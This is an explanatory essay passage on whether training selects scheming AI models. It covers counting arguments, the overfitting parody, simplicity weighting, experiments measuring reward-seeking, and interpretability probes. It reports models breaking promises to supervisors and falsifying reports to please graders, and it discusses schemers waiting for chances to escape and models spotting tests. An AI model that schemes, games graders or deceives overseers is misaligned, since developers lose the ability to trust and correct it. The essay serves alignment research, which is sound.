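- A misgeneralised model wants something else that nearly always goes along with gold coins.
- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself.
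- A schemer wants something in the longer term, such as paperclips or happiness, and seeks reward as a step towards power.

The first three kinds of model must have fairly specific goals, while a schemer can have almost any goal, provided that doing well in training is a good route to power.

What Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument goes straight from "there are more possible schemers" to "training will probably select one". With Ω for the number of models of each kind and p̄ for their average training probability,

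P(schemer)/P(non-schemer) = (Ω_S/Ω_N) × (p̄_S/p̄_N).

The strict argument uses only the first ratio, so it works only if the second is close to 1. Carlsmith doubts that it is, because the kinds of model differ in ways that could affect which kind training produces. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we can't conclude that Bob ate Chinese food, because he may prefer Mexican.

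Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good reason to think training avoids it. He calls this argument unprincipled and informal, but says it is the one that influences his view. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that has coherent goals and understands its situation, if developers train it with standard methods. That figure reflects all his arguments for and against, and he attributes a "decent portion" of it to counting.

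He also shows how selection could overcome a huge imbalance in the counts. Suppose schemer-like goals outnumber the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset this, and a large training run may have more than a million. But those steps must favour non-schemers. If both kinds of model earn the same reward, selection for reward shrinks both groups equally and the odds stay at 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. If each step favoured non-schemers by even 1%, about 7,000 steps would cancel the imbalance.

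### The same argument about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits gets the training examples right and can do almost anything on other inputs. There are "more" networks that overfit, so by the same reasoning as the counting argument, training should nearly always produce one.

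Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples. If these functions were equally likely, a network's chance of correctly adding more than half of the remaining pairs would be about one in 10^185,000,000. Yet trained networks generalise, although they can also overfit, as the poisoned image classifier showed.

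Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such reasoning to the creationist argument that evolution could not have found a working protein because hardly any sequences of amino acids make one. The count may be correct, but natural selection doesn't pick sequences at random.

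The parody refutes the strict argument, because it shows that training can favor one kind of solution even when another kind outnumbers it by 10^185,000,000 to 1. It doesn't show that schemers are rare, because overfitting causes errors on new examples, whereas a schemer would get those examples right too. Neural networks' success on test data is therefore strong evidence against overfitting but much weaker evidence against scheming.

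To conclude that scheming is unlikely, Belrose and Pope need a premise of their own, that training disfavours schemers by a larger factor than they outnumber non-schemers. They argue that deep networks behave rather like collections of shallow ones, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. They add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a chance to escape. These tendencies may matter less for models that write out their reasoning, since they can spread a long chain over many steps.

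Belrose and Pope also doubt that we can count goals. The argument depends on a network having a separate slot that could hold any goal. They expect training to produce a collection of habits triggered by context, and they see "goal" as our summary of the resulting behaviour. Even if a network had an explicit internal objective, the whole system might not pursue it. In their example, a hospital system generates many plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever, rather than clever plots to prevent lawsuits.

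Carlsmith's 25% estimate applies only to models with coherent goals, and this objection is mostly about whether training produces such models. If it rarely does, the estimate could be right and scheming could still be rare.

### Counting programs instead of goals

Defenders of counting can answer that the parody counts functions when it should count parameter settings. In the experiments on random networks, choosing functions with equal probability gave no generalisation, but choosing parameter settings with equal probability often did. The parody therefore doesn't rule out weighting parameter settings equally. However, nobody has measured how much of parameter space schemers fill, and the evidence only partly supports the volume hypothesis.

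Another option is to weight programs by simplicity. Carlsmith reports that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger pictures training as selecting a model with probability proportional to its simplicity. A model is simple in this sense if its algorithm takes little code to write down. We can make this precise by giving a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). If no program is the beginning of another, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1.

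Under this weighting, programs that memorise the sums have far less weight than a program that adds. Storing the 992 sums takes about 14 bits each, or 14,000 in all, so all the programs that store them, whatever they do with other inputs, have a combined weight of at most about 2^(−14,000). If a program that adds takes 1,000 bits, it outweighs all of them combined by a factor of about 10^3,900.

But some programs that generalise badly are short. "Add the numbers, unless the first is 7,314" also fits the examples if 7,314 isn't among them, and it needs only a few dozen bits more than plain addition. A schemer resembles this program more than a memoriser, because it does what its developers want unless a particular kind of opportunity arises. So schemers may still be common after weighting, even though memorisers are rare.

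We can apply the same weighting to goals. Hubinger's toy analysis, as Carlsmith describes it, assumes that all models share the same knowledge and planning procedure and differ only in their goals. Suppose the intended goal takes g bits. Let scheming goal j take ℓ_j bits, and let every schemer need m extra bits for the reasoning that leads from its goal to good behaviour in training. Then

P(schemer)/P(training saint) = 2^(g−m) × Σ 2^(−ℓ_j).

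If the descriptions of goals follow the same rule as programs, the goals' weights add up to at most 1. For example, the weights of 2¹⁰⁰ goals with 100-bit descriptions add up to exactly 1. With this weighting, a long list of goals cannot make scheming likely by itself. For scheming to be likely, g must also be larger than m. If g is 30 and m is 20, the odds are at most 1,024 to 1 in favour of scheming. If g is 20 and m is 30, they are at least 1,024 to 1 against it.

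Carlsmith suspects that g is small. Any capable model already has to represent concepts such as honesty and reward, so its goal only needs to point to one of them. He roughly estimates that even storing such a concept from scratch would take at most about a millionth of a trillion-parameter model's capacity. He also guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a schemer needs a computation to check whether seeking reward still serves its long-term goal. If the model never uses this check during training, the check may degrade, leaving a model that simply seeks reward.

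Nobody has measured g or m, and both depend on the language we use to describe the programs. Belrose and Pope warn that if we choose a language that gives likely models short descriptions, "simple" just means "likely" and the argument is circular.

The table shows how the predictions depend on the weighting.

| Weighting | Overfitting | Scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Every function equal | Almost certain, contrary to experience | Goals not counted |
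| Every goal equal | Goals not counted | Almost certain, if scheming pays |
| Every parameter setting equal | Often avoided with enough data | Unknown |
| Programs weighted by simplicity | Memorisers lose, short exceptions may survive | Depends on g − m |
| Carlsmith's four kinds of model equal | Not applicable | 25% |

The last figure matches Carlsmith's estimate only by coincidence, since he reached his by overall judgement.

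### Does training teach models to please the grader?

Experiments can test some of these weights directly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers intend or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the two motives produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

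To separate them, the team gave models false beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and the company's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. With R for the share of answers that use single quotes, the measure is

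gap = R(grader wants single, leadership wants double) − R(grader wants double, leadership wants single).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents had to describe both parties because models that read about only one tended to assume the other wanted the same thing.

The researchers first tried the method on three versions of an open model, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tests, perhaps because it had learned its role less thoroughly.

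They then examined four stages of a reinforcement learning run, without safety training, for OpenAI's o3 model. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in favour of the grader over users, the leadership and European law all grew between the early and late stages. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short programming problems, but results were mixed on some other tasks.

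Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of training | Broke promise if grader rewards finishing the task | Broke promise if grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and about 68 at the late stage. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

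These results suggest that this run moved weight away from models that simply share their developers' goals, but they don't show that it moved weight towards schemers. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both seeking approval for its own sake and seeking it as a means to something else. If the late model does the first, a single, specific goal gained weight even though it adds almost nothing to the count of possible goals. That would be hard to explain if every goal were equally likely.

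The effect may also depend on the training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. As with the Clock and the Pizza, a probability that holds for one training procedure may not hold for another.

### Why a trait spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) aims to explain such changes. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Most arguments about why traits spread are still qualitative, and van der Weij and colleagues want to use measurements to compare and test them.

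An equation that the geneticist George Price developed for evolution shows the basic idea. Suppose a model uses strategy i with probability p_i, and one round of training multiplies that probability by w_i/w̄, where w̄ is the average of the w_i. Let z_i be 1 if the strategy has some trait and 0 if it doesn't. The share of behaviour with the trait then changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄,

where Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive if strategies with the trait tend to do better than average. Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and that w is 1.2 for these and 1 for the rest. One round raises the share to 11.8%, and twenty rounds raise it to 81%.

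A trait can spread without being rewarded itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which reward depended only on the quality of an action. A second trait, which did not affect the reward, became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. If no action had the trait at the start, its frequency did not change.

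The covariance weights each strategy by its current probability, so the number of strategies with a trait has no separate effect. A million possible scheming goals have no influence on this process if the model never acts on any of them, while one strategy that starts at 0.1% can take over. And if a schemer and a reward-seeker always earn the same reward, their w is the same and the ratio between them never changes. A counting argument about these two therefore needs a premise about where reinforcement learning starts, or about some cost that only one of them pays. (Real networks are messier than this equation, because an update that strengthens one strategy also alters others and can create new ones.)

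The starting point does seem to affect the outcome of reinforcement learning. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, found that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours a language model learned in pretraining. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, and *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training can only reward or penalise motives that the model tries out. A model's initial behaviours come largely from its pretraining text, which is far from a uniform draw from all possible goals.

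*Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reward-seeking could begin with a very low probability and still dominate if training was diverse enough. For example, if 1,000 rounds of training are split evenly across 10 environments, a skill that works in only one of them has 100 chances to be reinforced. With 100 environments, it has only 10, while a habit that works everywhere still has 1,000. Scheming could benefit in the same way because a schemer also seeks reward everywhere, so this mechanism doesn't favour either strategy over the other.

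Salient features of the training tasks also strongly influenced which goals agents pursued in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), which trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. In an earlier, well-known case, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. That goal was unintended but closely tied to the training environment, unlike an arbitrary entry on a list of possible goals.

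Developers can also try to change which solutions training favours. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations, to test whether good behaviour would carry over to situations outside training. Even if it does, that would not prove the model has good goals, because a model that had learned to please graders might also behave better in new situations.

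### Telling a schemer from a reward-seeker

If two candidates behave alike in every test, the tests don't change the odds between them. This is why the dispute over counting matters. It is also where interpretability could help most, because evidence from inside a model can favour one candidate over the other.

Some of this evidence already exists in Anthropic's findings on two of its models, which Højmark and colleagues review. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found that internal representations differed between training environments that were easier to cheat in and those that were harder. When they suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour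 changed and it earned less reward.

The first finding shows awareness but not motive, since an honest student also knows when there is an exam. The experiment on Fable 5 is stronger evidence, because it shows that the representation helped produce the rewarded behaviour. But a schemer and a reward-seeker would both rely on such a representation.

Based on Redwood Research's description, researchers could also look for the check on whether seeking reward still serves a further goal. This check might rarely be active in ordinary training, so they would need situations that trigger it. For example, they could make the model believe that the grader's scores no longer affect its future. The model should then keep seeking approval if it wants approval for its own sake, and stop if it wants approval only as a means. Behaviour alone might still mislead, because some models recognise such set-ups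 as tests. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user.

Good internal evidence could outweigh even an enormous count. If the odds started at 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of a model being a schemer, 24 independent findings, each 20 times as likely in a non-schemer, would be enough to reverse them. Getting independent findings is the difficult part, because 24 results from the same probe could all share one flaw.
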